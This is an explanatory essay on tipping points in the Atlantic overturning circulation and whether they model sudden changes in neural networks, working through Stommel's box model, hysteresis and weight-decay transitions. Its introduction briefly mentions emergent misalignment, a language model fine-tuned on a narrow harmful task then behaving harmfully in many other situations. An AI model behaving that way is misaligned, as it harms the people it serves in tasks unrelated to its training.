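# Abrupt shifts in the North Atlantic overturning circulation as a model for sudden changes in trained AI systems

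## The Atlantic overturning circulation, the ice-age record and trained networks

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of ocean currents that carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. The heat it moves helps keep western Europe mild and affects where the tropical rain belt lies. During the last ice age, the climate around the North Atlantic jumped repeatedly between cold and warmer states, often within decades, and most climate scientists think the AMOC played a leading part. In a common explanation, the circulation crossed a threshold and switched from one mode of flow to another.

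Artificial neural networks can also change abruptly during training. A network may fail on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples, then rather suddenly begin to succeed, which researchers call grokking. A language model trained on a narrow harmful task may begin to behave harmfully in many other situations, which they call emergent misalignment. Both superficially resemble the abrupt shifts in the ocean's circulation. It is less clear whether understanding those shifts helps us predict when a network will change, identify the cause, or reverse the change.

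### The circulation and its unit

Oceanographers measure the circulation in sverdrups (Sv), where one sverdrup is a flow of one million cubic metres of water a second. *Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N* (McCarthy, Hug and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean strength of 17.0 Sv between April 2004 and January 2023, based on records from RAPID, a line of moored instruments across the Atlantic. Ten-day values ranged from −4.3 Sv, a brief reversal, to 32.3 Sv.

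They found a weakening of 1.0 Sv per decade underneath that variability, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 1.6. They contrast this with the roughly 5 Sv per decade needed for a collapse by mid-century. That comparison assumes a steady decline, but a system with a threshold may not weaken at a steady rate. ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) summarises measurements from four such arrays, which also show a decline over two decades. The decline is strongest along the ocean's western boundary, and a strengthening along the eastern boundary partly masks it in the total.

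Physical feedbacks give reason to suspect that the circulation can run in more than one way. Malmierca-Vallet and Sime (2023), in *Dansgaard–Oeschger events in climate models*, describe how a strong circulation maintains itself. It brings warm, salty water into the subpolar North Atlantic, where the warmth keeps sea ice back and the open water loses heat to the air, grows denser and sinks, which keeps the circulation going. A weak circulation also maintains itself, because it brings less salt and heat, so sea ice spreads and insulates the water beneath it, and little water becomes dense enough to sink.

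### Temperature in Greenland ice

Climate scientists infer the temperature of ice-age Greenland from its ice. The share of heavy oxygen (oxygen-18) in snow varies with temperature, and each year's snowfall buries the last, so a core drilled through the ice sheet provides a record of how temperature changed over time. Converting that record to degrees is harder. Early researchers used the relation between oxygen and temperature found across Greenland today and estimated jumps of about 7 °C. Temperatures measured down the borehole later showed that this relation does not hold for the ice age.

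Kindler, Guillevic and colleagues (2014), in *Temperature reconstruction from 10 to 120 kyr b2k*, used nitrogen in trapped air to estimate the size of abrupt warmings. The top 50 to 100 metres of an ice sheet are firn, compacted snow through which air can still move. When the surface warms abruptly, the bottom of the firn stays cold for a while. Gas spreads through firn about ten times faster than heat does, so heavy nitrogen collects at the cold end before the temperature evens out. As the firn turns to ice, bubbles trap this excess nitrogen, and the researchers calculated the warming from the amount.

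The warmings they reconstructed are the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, named after two pioneers of ice-core research. They ranged from 5 °C to 16.5 °C, each with an uncertainty of ±3 °C. Most took no more than a few decades, and one well-resolved transition took about 21 years. Temperatures then fell gradually over hundreds to a few thousand years before dropping quickly back to full cold, so an event plotted against time looks like a sawtooth. Kindler and colleagues count 25 events, while Brashear, Jones and colleagues (2025) count approximately 30 in *Shifts in Greenland interannual climate variability lead Dansgaard–Oeschger abrupt warming*.

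Researchers usually interpret the sharpest jump in the ice-core record, an abrupt warming, as the overturning circulation resuming rather than collapsing. The Global Tipping Points (2023) report describes a "rapid resurgence" of a much weaker and perhaps collapsed flow. Anyone who uses the ocean as a model for trained networks therefore has to count recovery among the abrupt shifts, and cannot assume that it is slow and orderly.

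The best direct evidence comes from a Bermuda Rise sediment core covering the period from 60,000 to 25,000 years ago, which Henry, McManus and colleagues studied in *North Atlantic ocean circulation and abrupt climate change during the last glaciation*. Uranium dissolved in seawater decays into protactinium and thorium at a fixed ratio of 0.093. Thorium settles to the sea floor within about 30 years, but protactinium stays in the water for about 200, long enough for a vigorous deep current to carry much of it away. A low ratio of protactinium to thorium in the sediment therefore indicates a strong circulation. The ratio averaged 0.061 in warm phases and 0.080 in cold ones. It reached 0.095 in the cold phases that included large discharges of icebergs from Hudson Strait, so the deep flow was exporting almost no protactinium then.

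Henry and colleagues also found that the deep water changed about two centuries before Greenland's temperature did. The evidence for this lead is mainly carbon isotopes. The protactinium signal changes roughly in step with temperature and supports a lead only after correction for its slow response. Mitsui and Boers (2024), in *Statistical precursor signals for Dansgaard–Oeschger cooling transitions*, write that the prevailing view involves a switching circulation, but that researchers still debate whether the circulation drove the events or responded to changes in air, sea and ice.

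### Training a neural network

A neural network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for useful weights. The people training the network choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. At each step, a program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

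The training set is usually too big to use in full at every step, so the program draws a small random batch of examples and follows the gradient for that batch. The batch gradient matches the full gradient on average but differs from it at any given step, so the weights jitter as they descend. Many training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight w then becomes w − η(g + cw), where g is the batch gradient, c is the strength of the decay, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

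Developers normally train a language model at length on text, then refine it in a phase called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that capability gains increasingly come from this later phase. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, which takes more gradient steps on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces answers or actions, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's behaviour then helps determine what it learns from next, which does not happen in training on a fixed set of text.

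A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) distinguishes training on a fact, which updates the weights, from putting the fact in the prompt, which leaves them unchanged. Developers have practical reasons for freezing a model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights, though it also proposes a way for released models to keep learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) takes frozen weights as given and looks for other ways to let deployed agents learn from feedback. So if an ordinary deployed model suddenly behaves differently, the cause is in its inputs, in the software and stored notes around it, or in new weights installed by the developer.

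### A ball in a changing landscape

Scientists who study abrupt change often picture a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position represents the state of the system. The ball has no momentum, so it always moves downhill. Each valley is a **regime**, and a ball nudged within it rolls back. A regime shift is a lasting move to another valley that is fast compared with the time the ball spends in either.

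The landscape can change shape while the ball sits in it. A **forcing** is an outside influence that reshapes the landscape, such as meltwater or carbon dioxide for the ocean. A **slow variable** also reshapes the landscape, but it is part of the system and changes much more slowly than the rest. The **threshold** is the value of the forcing or slow variable at which the ball's valley disappears.

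Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, give an equation that makes the picture exact. Leaving out noise and choosing the simplest constants, it reads

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

where x is the position of the ball and φ the forcing. With φ at zero there are valleys at x = −1 and x = +1 and a hilltop between them at 0. Put the ball in the right-hand valley and lower φ slowly. The valley bottom and the hilltop approach each other, and at φ ≈ −0.385 they merge at x ≈ 0.58. The ball then runs left until it stops near −1.15. Bringing φ back to zero does not bring the ball back, since by then the left-hand valley holds it. That takes a φ above +0.385. This dependence on history is hysteresis.

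A neural network's loss can be pictured as a landscape, with the loss plotted as height over all possible weights. If the data and training settings are fixed, this landscape, averaged over batches, stays the same while training moves the network across it. The threshold explanation requires the landscape itself to change, so the resemblance is misleading.

### Three routes to a regime shift

The ball can also end up somewhere else without its valley vanishing. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three tipping mechanisms for a general system, dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)), where the input λ changes with time.

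In the threshold route, λ passes a value at which the current regime stops being stable. Mathematicians call such a value a bifurcation point.

In a noise-induced shift, the system's current state remains stable, but random fluctuations push the system into another state. These fluctuations may come from a faster part of the same system. The climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann, for example, proposed treating weather as random disturbances to the slow climate of oceans and ice. Such shifts can be very rare: in one simple model of the global climate that Ashwin and colleagues discuss, noise moves the planet between a warm and a cold state about once in 100,000 years. In a network, the obvious candidate for the source of these fluctuations is the random choice of training batches.

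The rate-induced shift is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose the valley keeps its shape and merely slides sideways. Freeze it at any moment and the ball has a perfectly good regime to sit in. But the ball can only roll so fast. Ashwin and colleagues work through the case

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

with λ rising at a steady rate r. The slope of the valley can move the ball at a speed of at most μ. If r is below μ, a ball that starts at the bottom trails a little behind the moving valley and stays in it. If r is above μ, the valley slides out from under the ball. No regime has lost its stability at any point along the way.

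van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found this behaviour in a full climate model. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the overturning circulation survived 5.5 °C of global warming. At 2.5 and at 5 parts per million a year, its collapse began at about 2 °C. (The actual rise over the past decade was 2.6.) The same model also has an ordinary threshold, at about 0.5 Sv of extra fresh water, and the researchers held the fresh water just short of it, at 0.45 Sv, to correct for a circulation that is too stable in the model. So a single simulated ocean can shift by different routes depending on what pushes it. These are results from one model, and they leave open whether carbon dioxide has a threshold of its own.

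Knowing the route matters because the remedies differ. Staying below a critical level prevents a threshold shift, but preventing a rate-induced one requires changing the forcing more slowly. The chance of a warning also differs, because a valley flattens before it vanishes, whereas a large random kick can arrive without any change in the valley's depth. Real cases can also mix the routes. The usual analysis of a threshold assumes that the forcing drifts much more slowly than the system recovers from a nudge. Ashwin and colleagues say there is no prior reason to expect this of any given system. Fine-tuning seems to fit the assumption poorly, since the developer swaps one set of training examples for another between one step and the next.

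### Four demands on a template

The ocean account can serve as a template for sudden changes in AI systems only if it supplies four things that each have a counterpart in the network.

1. There must be two stable states, both available under the same conditions. Even for the ocean this is an inference: *Discontinuous stochastic forcing in Greenland ice core data* (2025) describes it as "commonly hypothesised".
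2. There must be an identifiable push, something one could in principle measure and hold back.
3. There must be a warning before the shift, or else a reason why none should come.
4. There must be a rule for recovery that says how far one has to reverse the push, and whether reversing it is enough.

An analogy can meet these demands to very different degrees. In the weakest case, two fields share only a word. Fang and colleagues recount that "tipping point" first described abrupt social change and that climate science adopted it later, but the shared term doesn't imply that neighbourhoods and oceans obey the same law. A shared picture is more useful, because the ball and its valleys suggest what to look for in a new system, such as a second regime or a difference between the way out and the way back. But one can draw valleys for almost any system that stays in one state for a while and then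 changes, so the picture rules out very little.

A shared equation limits how both systems can behave. Near the kind of threshold described above, the distance from the valley bottom to the hilltop shrinks as the square root of the forcing that remains before the threshold. If the remaining forcing falls to a quarter, a disturbance half as large is enough to tip the system over. An experimenter who measured that distance at a few settings could estimate where the threshold lies before reaching it, and the estimate could be proved wrong. To apply the prediction to a network, someone has to identify which measurable quantities correspond to x and φ, and show that x responds to φ as the equation requires.

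## How freshwater can push the ocean circulation past a threshold

Seawater gets denser as it cools and becomes saltier. In the subtropical Atlantic, more water evaporates than falls as rain, which leaves the surface salty. The overturning circulation carries this salty water north, where it loses heat to the air and becomes cold and salty enough to sink. The sunken water flows south at depth, and more of the salty surface water flows in to replace it. The flow therefore maintains the saltiness it depends on. Rahmstorf, in *Is the Atlantic Overturning Circulation Approaching a Tipping Point?*, compares this to the chicken and the egg.

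The loop can also run the other way. If rain or meltwater freshens the north, the surface water there becomes lighter and less of it sinks. The flow then slows and carries less salt north, which makes the water there even fresher. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback (advection is transport by a current), or the salt feedback for short.

The salt feedback amplifies a slowdown in the circulation, but other feedbacks counteract it. For example, a slower flow delivers less heat, so the northern water gets colder and denser, which works against the slowdown. According to *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points*, the circulation collapses only when the salt feedback outweighs the stabilising feedbacks.

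### Stommel's two vessels

In *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow*, the American oceanographer Henry Stommel (1961) worked out a simple case in which this happens. He imagined two stirred vessels of water, one with warm, salty surroundings and one with cold, fresh surroundings. An overflow joins them at the top and a thin tube joins them at the bottom. The denser water flows through the tube towards the lighter water. Heat passes through the vessel walls faster than salt does.

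For one choice of constants, Stommel found three steady flows. In the strongest, temperature determines which water is denser, and water runs through the tube from the cold vessel to the warm one at a rate of 1.1 (in scaled units). In another, salinity determines which is denser, and water runs the opposite way at 0.23. The third flow lies between these two, running from cold to warm at 0.30, and is unstable, so the slightest disturbance grows. Stommel pointed out that a change in the tube's resistance could make the temperature-driven flow jump to the reversed one, and that the flow would stay reversed after the resistance returned to its original value. Marotzke (2026), in *Stommel's 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability*, writes that this work had no scientific precedent and that oceanographers were very slow to take it up.

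Eli Tziperman's Harvard course notes, *The Stommel model*, simplify the problem by holding both temperatures fixed, on the grounds that the air above sets them, so only the salinities can change. In *Ocean Gyres and Abrupt Change in the Thermohaline Circulation*, Longworth, Marotzke and Stocker also tried letting the temperatures vary and found no qualitative difference.

Take two well-mixed boxes of equal size, a cold one in the north and a warm one in the south. Let ΔT be how much warmer the southern box is and ΔS how much saltier. The flow is proportional to the difference in density:

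q = k(αΔT − βΔS)

Here α and β are the effects of temperature and salinity on density, and k is a constant. A positive q means that water sinks in the north, as it does today. The equation has a minus sign because the northern water is denser for being colder but less dense for being less salty.

Evaporation in the south and rain in the north change the salinity of the two boxes at a rate F, in opposite directions. The flow mixes the boxes and reduces the contrast:

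dΔS/dt = 2F − 2|q|ΔS

Only the size of q matters in this equation, since an exchange of water evens out the salinity whichever way round it goes.

The last step is to compare salinity with temperature. Let y = βΔS/(αΔT), the effect of salinity on density as a fraction of the effect of temperature. The flow is then 1 − y, in units of the flow that there would be without any salinity contrast. With time in units of 1/(2kαΔT), the salinity equation becomes

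dy/dt = f − |1 − y|y

where f = βF/(k(αΔT)²) is the scaled freshwater input. All the constants have gone into this one number.

### Steady states and the loop

In a steady state, the freshwater input f equals the rate at which the flow removes the salinity contrast y. That rate is the strength of the flow times the contrast, |1 − y|y. Extra fresh water increases the contrast, so each unit of flow carries more salt north, but the greater contrast also slows the flow. When y is small, the first effect is larger, and removal rises to match the input. For northward flow, removal is greatest at y = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The strong flow therefore exists only up to f = 1/4, where it has half the strength it had with no freshwater input.

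For a northward flow (y below 1), the steady states are

y = (1 ± √(1 − 4f))/2

and for a reversed flow (y above 1) there is one more,

y = (1 + √(1 + 4f))/2

which exists for every positive f.

When f = 0.16, the first formula gives y = 0.2 and y = 0.8, and the second gives y ≈ 1.14. If a wet decade raises y from 0.2 to 0.3, the flow removes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is more than the 0.16 coming in, so y falls back. At y = 0.1 it removes only 0.09, so y rises again. The state at 0.2 is therefore stable, and the same check shows that the one at 1.14 is too. The state at 0.8 is unstable, and corresponds to the hilltop between two valleys in the landscape picture. If y rises to 0.85, removal drops to about 0.13, so y keeps rising and the flow reverses. If y falls to 0.75, removal increases to about 0.19, so y keeps falling until it reaches 0.2.

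At f = 0.16, a single pulse of fresh water has to raise y by more than 0.6 to make the circulation collapse. Closer to the threshold, a smaller pulse is enough. At f = 0.2275, the forcing is a quarter as far from the threshold as at 0.16, and the gap between valley and hilltop is half as wide, at 0.3. This is the square-root rule for a valley that is about to vanish, with the density contrast (y) as the position of the ball and the supply of fresh water (f) as the forcing.

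The hysteresis loop begins with no freshwater input, where y = 0 and the flow is 1. As f rises slowly, the flow weakens to 0.8 at f = 0.16 and to 0.5 at f = 0.25. Slightly beyond that, no steady northward flow is possible, and the salinity contrast grows until y settles near 1.21, with a reversed flow of about 0.21. If f then falls below 0.25, the strong regime becomes available again, but the boxes stay in the reversed one. The reversed flow is 0.14 at f = 0.16 and about 0.05 at f = 0.05. Undoing the collapse requires removing all the freshwater input. At f = 0, the reversed state meets the hilltop at y = 1, and any small nudge toward lower y sends y back to 0.

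The reversal is probably an artefact of such a simple model. According to the Harvard notes, the circulation in more realistic models seems to weaken or vanish at high freshwater input, but it doesn't reverse.

### What the two boxes leave out

Winds drive large horizontal loops of current, called gyres, which carry salt north regardless of the overturning. Longworth and colleagues added them as a mixing term of strength D, which changes the equation to dy/dt = f − |1 − y|y − Dy. The collapse threshold rises from 1/4 to (1 + D)²/4, since the gyres help remove the salinity contrast. But the recovery threshold rises faster, from 0 to D. With D = 0.5 the circulation collapses at f = 0.5625 and recovers at 0.5, so the range of f in which both strong and reversed flow are stable is only a quarter as wide as before. At D = 1 that range disappears, and the flow passes from strong to reversed without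 it. Longworth and colleagues found that the values of D where such changes happen lie within the range that climate models use, so a salt feedback isn't enough to guarantee two regimes.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the ocean. A single pair of boxes covers one hemisphere, but the real circulation crosses the equator. *Thermohaline circulation stability* uses a model with a box at each end of the ocean and one in the tropics. In this model, slowly adding fresh water at one end leads to no threshold if the input at the other end rises by a large enough fraction of that amount. *The Effects of a Constructed Closure of the Bering Strait on AMOC* (2025) reports that closing the strait between Alaska and Siberia in a climate model called CLIMBER-X made the circulation collapse at a lower freshwater input. With the strait open, the flow of fresh water through it from the Pacific to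 the Arctic fell by almost half as the circulation weakened towards its threshold.

### The threshold in sverdrups

Rahmstorf, Crucifix and colleagues (2005), in *Thermohaline circulation hysteresis*, convert Stommel's one-quarter into a real amount of water with the formula

F = αQ/(4βcρS₀)

where Q is the heat that the circulation carries north, c and ρ are the heat capacity and density of seawater, and S₀ is a reference salinity. The unknown constant k has dropped out. For a heat transport of one petawatt (10¹⁵ watts), typical of the Atlantic, the formula gives 0.24 Sv. For comparison, if the entire Greenland ice sheet melted over a thousand years, the meltwater would average about 0.1 Sv.

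They then compared 11 climate models of intermediate complexity, which simplify the ocean, the atmosphere or both to make very long runs practical. In each model, they added fresh water to the Atlantic between 20°N and 50°N. The standard rate of increase was 0.05 Sv per thousand years, so a full experiment took about 20,000 model years. All 11 models traced a hysteresis loop, and most of the curves had the rounded shape that Stommel's equation predicts. I would give this result the most weight because the models are built so differently.

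However, the models differed in where today's climate sits on the loop. The extra fresh water needed to reach the threshold ranged from less than 0.1 Sv to more than 0.5 Sv. In seven models today's climate could support either regime, and in the other four it could support only the strong one.

Some of the curves also dropped in sudden steps, which Rahmstorf and colleagues attribute to changes in convection, the vertical mixing by which dense surface water sinks. Where convection stops, rain collects in a light surface layer that makes it harder for convection to restart. This second self-reinforcing process is more local than the salt feedback and can shut down part of the circulation by itself.

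Alkhayuon, Ashwin and colleagues (2019), in *Basin bifurcations, oscillatory instability and rate-induced thresholds for AMOC*, studied a model with five boxes: the North Atlantic, the tropical Atlantic, the Southern Ocean, the Indo-Pacific and the deep water. Its constants come from runs of a full climate model, FAMOUS. At pre-industrial carbon dioxide levels, the strong flow loses stability at 0.22 Sv of added fresh water, close to Stommel's figure. In Stommel's model this happens when the valley and hilltop merge, but in the five-box model it happens slightly before they would merge, when small oscillations around the strong state start to grow (a Hopf bifurcation). Just before that point, the set of conditions from which the ocean returns to the strong flow shrinks abruptly from unlimited to small, so a modest disturbance in almost any direction can then cause a collapse.

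For a long time nobody had traced a full hysteresis loop in a state-of-the-art climate model, because it took too much computing time. Some researchers suspected that such models would have no threshold, since they include more stabilising feedbacks. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reported a threshold in the Community Earth System Model (CESM). As the freshwater input rose by 0.0003 Sv a year, the circulation collapsed around model year 1758, when the input was about 0.53 Sv. By then the circulation had weakened from 17 Sv to about 10 Sv, a little more than the half of its initial strength that Stommel's model predicts. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2023) described what happened in the same simulation, which ran for 4,400 model years in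 all, when the freshwater input was lowered again. The circulation recovered only once the input had fallen to about 0.1 Sv, partly because sea ice hindered the recovery.

The ocean model Veros has a threshold too, at about 0.36 Sv, but both regimes are stable over only a very narrow range of freshwater input. *Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024), which used Veros, also computes the unstable state between the regimes, which corresponds to y = 0.8 in the two-box example.

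| Model | Fresh water at collapse (Sv) | Width of loop (Sv) |
|---|---|---|
| Stommel's formula at one petawatt (Rahmstorf and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 11 intermediate models (Rahmstorf and colleagues) | under 0.1 to over 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Five boxes, pre-industrial CO₂ (Alkhayuon and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Five boxes, doubled CO₂ (Alkhayuon and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Veros (*Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*) | 0.36 | very narrow |
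| CESM (van Westen and Dijkstra) | 0.53 | about 0.4 |

The existence of a freshwater threshold is thus much better supported than any particular value for it. The CESM figure is probably too high for the real ocean. At the start of that simulation, the circulation carries salt out of the Atlantic, whereas observations indicate that it carries salt in. Van Westen and Dijkstra expect that correcting this error would make both collapse and recovery occur at much smaller freshwater inputs.

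### Fresh water and warm air

Almost all of these experiments add fresh water but don't change greenhouse gas levels. Global warming adds fresh water to the North Atlantic, but it also warms the air, and warmer air takes less heat out of the sea. Surface water then stays warm and light even if its salinity hasn't changed. In *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, a report on an expert workshop, MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) call this reduced cooling perhaps the more likely way for warming to change the circulation.

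Warming of this kind can lower or raise the freshwater threshold, depending on the model. In the two-box model, it acts on ΔT, and the threshold is proportional to the square of ΔT. If the north warms enough to narrow the temperature contrast by 10%, the threshold falls by 19%. This calculation is unreliable on its own. In the five-box model, doubling carbon dioxide more than doubles the threshold, because the whole calibration changes along with the temperatures.

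*Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (2025) treats northern air temperature as a second forcing with its own threshold. van Westen and colleagues used a five-box model with the same two routes to interpret their warming experiments, in which fast warming caused a collapse that slow warming did not. They then let the effective freshwater input fall as the subpolar ocean warms, which helps to stabilise the flow. They argue that the circulation collapses only if the destabilising effects of rapid change overcome stabilising effects that build up slowly. Within the range they examined, they found no single level of global warming at which the circulation collapses, so a freshwater threshold can't be converted directly into a temperature threshold.

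### Slow forcing and fast response

Stommel's model is a threshold account in a strict sense because one feedback produces the two regimes and one outside parameter, f, determines which of them exist. It also requires f to change slowly compared with the time the water takes to adjust, so that the circulation stays near a steady state until that state disappears.

The CESM collapse comes close to this. In the hundred years after model year 1750, the circulation lost 8 Sv while the freshwater input rose by only 0.03 Sv. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra quantified this contrast by dividing the change in flow by the fresh water that had accumulated over the same period. They got 5.3 per year for their simulation and 0.36 for an older experiment that added fresh water at 1 Sv for 50 years. A value well above 1 means that internal feedbacks caused most of the change, and a value well below 1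 means that the fresh water forced it directly. Both experiments end with a very weak circulation, so an observer cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the system crossed a threshold or was forced directly by a large freshwater input.

Even a slow increase in freshwater may be too fast to locate the threshold accurately. In the FAMOUS runs the input rose by 1 Sv over 2,000 years, and Alkhayuon and colleagues note that the circulation stayed strong long after the input had passed the value at which the strong state ceased to exist. A threshold estimated from such a run is too high. For this reason, *The Role of Sea-ice Processes on the Probability of AMOC Transitions* (2024) used CESM runs with the input fixed at 0.18 and 0.45 Sv, starting from both arms of the loop.

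Because of the delay, briefly crossing a threshold can also be harmless. Alkhayuon and colleagues suddenly added 0.5 Sv of freshwater to a three-box version of their model at doubled carbon dioxide, where the threshold is 0.39 Sv. The circulation recovered if the extra water stopped within about 234 years. In other runs, they raised the input to 0.37 Sv over a century, held it there for 400 years and then withdrew it. Although the input never reached the threshold, the circulation collapsed when the withdrawal took 320 years, but not when it took 310.

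Alkhayuon and colleagues add that human influence on the climate is now changing about as fast as the overturning circulation can adjust, or faster. At that pace, the freshwater threshold still matters, but knowing its value is no longer enough to predict whether or when the circulation will collapse.

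## A trained network with two stable states

Deep linear networks trained with weight decay have measurable counterparts to the ball's position and the forcing. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that such a network can abruptly lose what it has learned as weight decay increases. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same kind of network to explain grokking. The network's two stable states closely match those in Stommel's model, but the explanation of grokking is much less certain.

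### One feature in a deep linear network

An ordinary network alternates multiplication by weights with a nonlinear operation, such as setting negative numbers to zero. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear operation, so it can only learn straight-line relationships between inputs and outputs. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

A feature is a pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern that tends to occur with it. Its strength η is the correlation between the two patterns. Many papers use η for the learning rate, but here it always means feature strength. Let λ be the strength that the network reproduces. At λ = 0 the network has learned nothing of the feature, and at λ = η it has learned all of it. Apart from a constant, the prediction error is ½(λ − η)².

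In a network with L layers, λ is the product of L weights, one from each layer. Weight decay of strength β adds ½βw² to the loss for every weight w. For a given product, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, so training settles at w = λ^(1/L) in each layer. The penalties then add up to (βL/2)λ^(2/L), and the total loss is

½(λ − η)² + (βL/2)λ^(2/L)

Ersoy and Wiesner omit the factor L from this loss, but their steady-state equation is correct only with it. Wang and Jacot (2023) include the factor in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. Ersoy and Wiesner also give two values of β for the same experiment. The thresholds and barrier heights below therefore come from the full formula.

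With two layers, the best λ is η − β, which falls smoothly to zero as the weight decay increases. With three layers, the benefit of learning a little of the feature grows as w³, while the penalty grows as w². The penalty is larger for small enough w, so λ = 0 is a local minimum at every positive β. Ziyin and Ueda proved more generally that, with two or more hidden layers (three or more layers of weights), the unlearned state is always a local minimum of the loss.

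### Where the learned state vanishes

In a steady state, the slope of the loss is zero. For three layers, this means either λ = 0 or

β = λ^(1/3)(η − λ)

Stommel's equation for the northward flow, f = y(1 − y), has the same form, in that the forcing must equal a quantity that rises to a maximum and then falls. For η = 0.8, the maximum is at λ = 0.2, where β is about 0.351. When β is below this value, there are two solutions for λ. The larger is the learned state, which is a valley, and the smaller is a hilltop between the learned and unlearned states. When β reaches 0.351, the two solutions merge and the learned state vanishes, as the strong circulation does in Stommel's model at f = 1/4.

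The learned state stops being the better one earlier than that, at β ≈ 0.295, where the two valleys are equally deep and the learned state is at λ = 0.4. At higher β, the learned state is metastable, meaning it survives small disturbances although the unlearned state has a lower loss. At lower β, the unlearned state is the metastable one.

| Weight decay β | Hilltop (λ) | Learned state (λ) | Barrier out of the unlearned state | Barrier out of the learned state |
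|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.0008 | 0.20 |
| 0.295 | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.093 | 0.34 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no other valley | 0 |

The square-root rule holds here too. At β = 0.32, the gap between the learned state and the hilltop is 0.25. At β ≈ 0.343, which is a quarter as far from the threshold, the gap is about half as large, at about 0.126.

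Suppose that β rises slowly from zero and then falls again. As β rises, λ declines from 0.8 to 0.2 and then drops to zero. The learned state becomes available again when β falls back to 0.351, but a network without noise stays at λ = 0. The valley around the unlearned state gets narrower and shallower as β falls, and disappears only when β reaches zero. The two-box ocean has the same one-sided recovery.

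Ersoy and Wiesner measured the upward half of this loop. Their network had three layers, 170 parameters and two features to learn, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. The formula gives thresholds of about 0.411 and 0.351 for these features. They raised β in steps of 0.01 and trained the network to convergence at each step. The error jumped at 0.36 and again at 0.42, the first steps above the calculated thresholds. The network and the ocean circulation therefore share a kind of equation whose predictions can be checked, at least in this very small network.

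Weight decay doesn't always have this effect. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, an older analysis of a different kind of network, found two coexisting states when weight decay was weak. Stronger weight decay removed the transition, much as strong gyres remove the two regimes from Stommel's model.

### Noise and the barrier

When β is constant, no valley vanishes, so only noise can move the network from one state to the other. The standard theory of such escapes comes from chemistry, where molecules need a chance burst of energy to react. The average waiting time is

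τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T)

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T measures the strength of the noise, and τ₀ depends on the shape of the landscape. Because of the exponential, small changes in the noise matter enormously. If the barrier is five times T, the exponential factor is about 150. Halving T raises it to about 22,000.

In training, a higher learning rate amplifies the noise from random batches and a larger batch size reduces it, so Ersoy and Wiesner take T to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The logarithm of the escape time should then rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate.

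To observe escapes, they first had to trap the network, so they trained it with β just above 0.36, which erased the weaker feature. They then lowered β and continued training, and the network took about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data) to relearn the feature. When they started with β at 0.43, which erased both features, the network took more than 7,000 epochs to relearn one and more than 10,000 to relearn both. A network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

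They then measured escape times at five learning rates, averaging each over 50 runs. The logarithm of the escape time was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same five settings would give an R² of about 0.91 if the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, with no barrier. They also kept the batch size at 64, so they tested only half of the predicted relation.

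The slope of the line is also a problem, because it implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculated for the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the shape of the landscape in 170 dimensions. But in the escape formula, that shape affects τ₀, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

The amount of weight decay in the trapping experiments is also unclear, because the text gives β = 0.32 and a figure caption gives 0.03. At 0.32, the full formula makes the unlearned state the better one for the weaker feature, and the barrier to leaving that state is three times as high as the barrier to returning. Noise should then mostly erase the feature. At 0.03, the learned state is far better, but the barrier to leaving the unlearned state is only about 0.00002, so low that slow movement across a nearly flat region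 could account for much of the delay.

A more basic objection comes from Wang and Jacot, who studied deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a table. They proved that batch noise can make such a network lose features but never gain them, provided that the weight decay and the learning rate are small enough. The one-feature model shows why. In a three-layer network, each update changes w in proportion to

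w²(η_b − w³) − βw

where η_b is the strength of the feature in the current batch. The choice of batch makes η_b fluctuate, but w² multiplies the fluctuation. Once w is smaller than β/η_b for every possible batch, every update shrinks it further. The noise therefore fades away in the unlearned state, where an escape would need it most, whereas the standard formula assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

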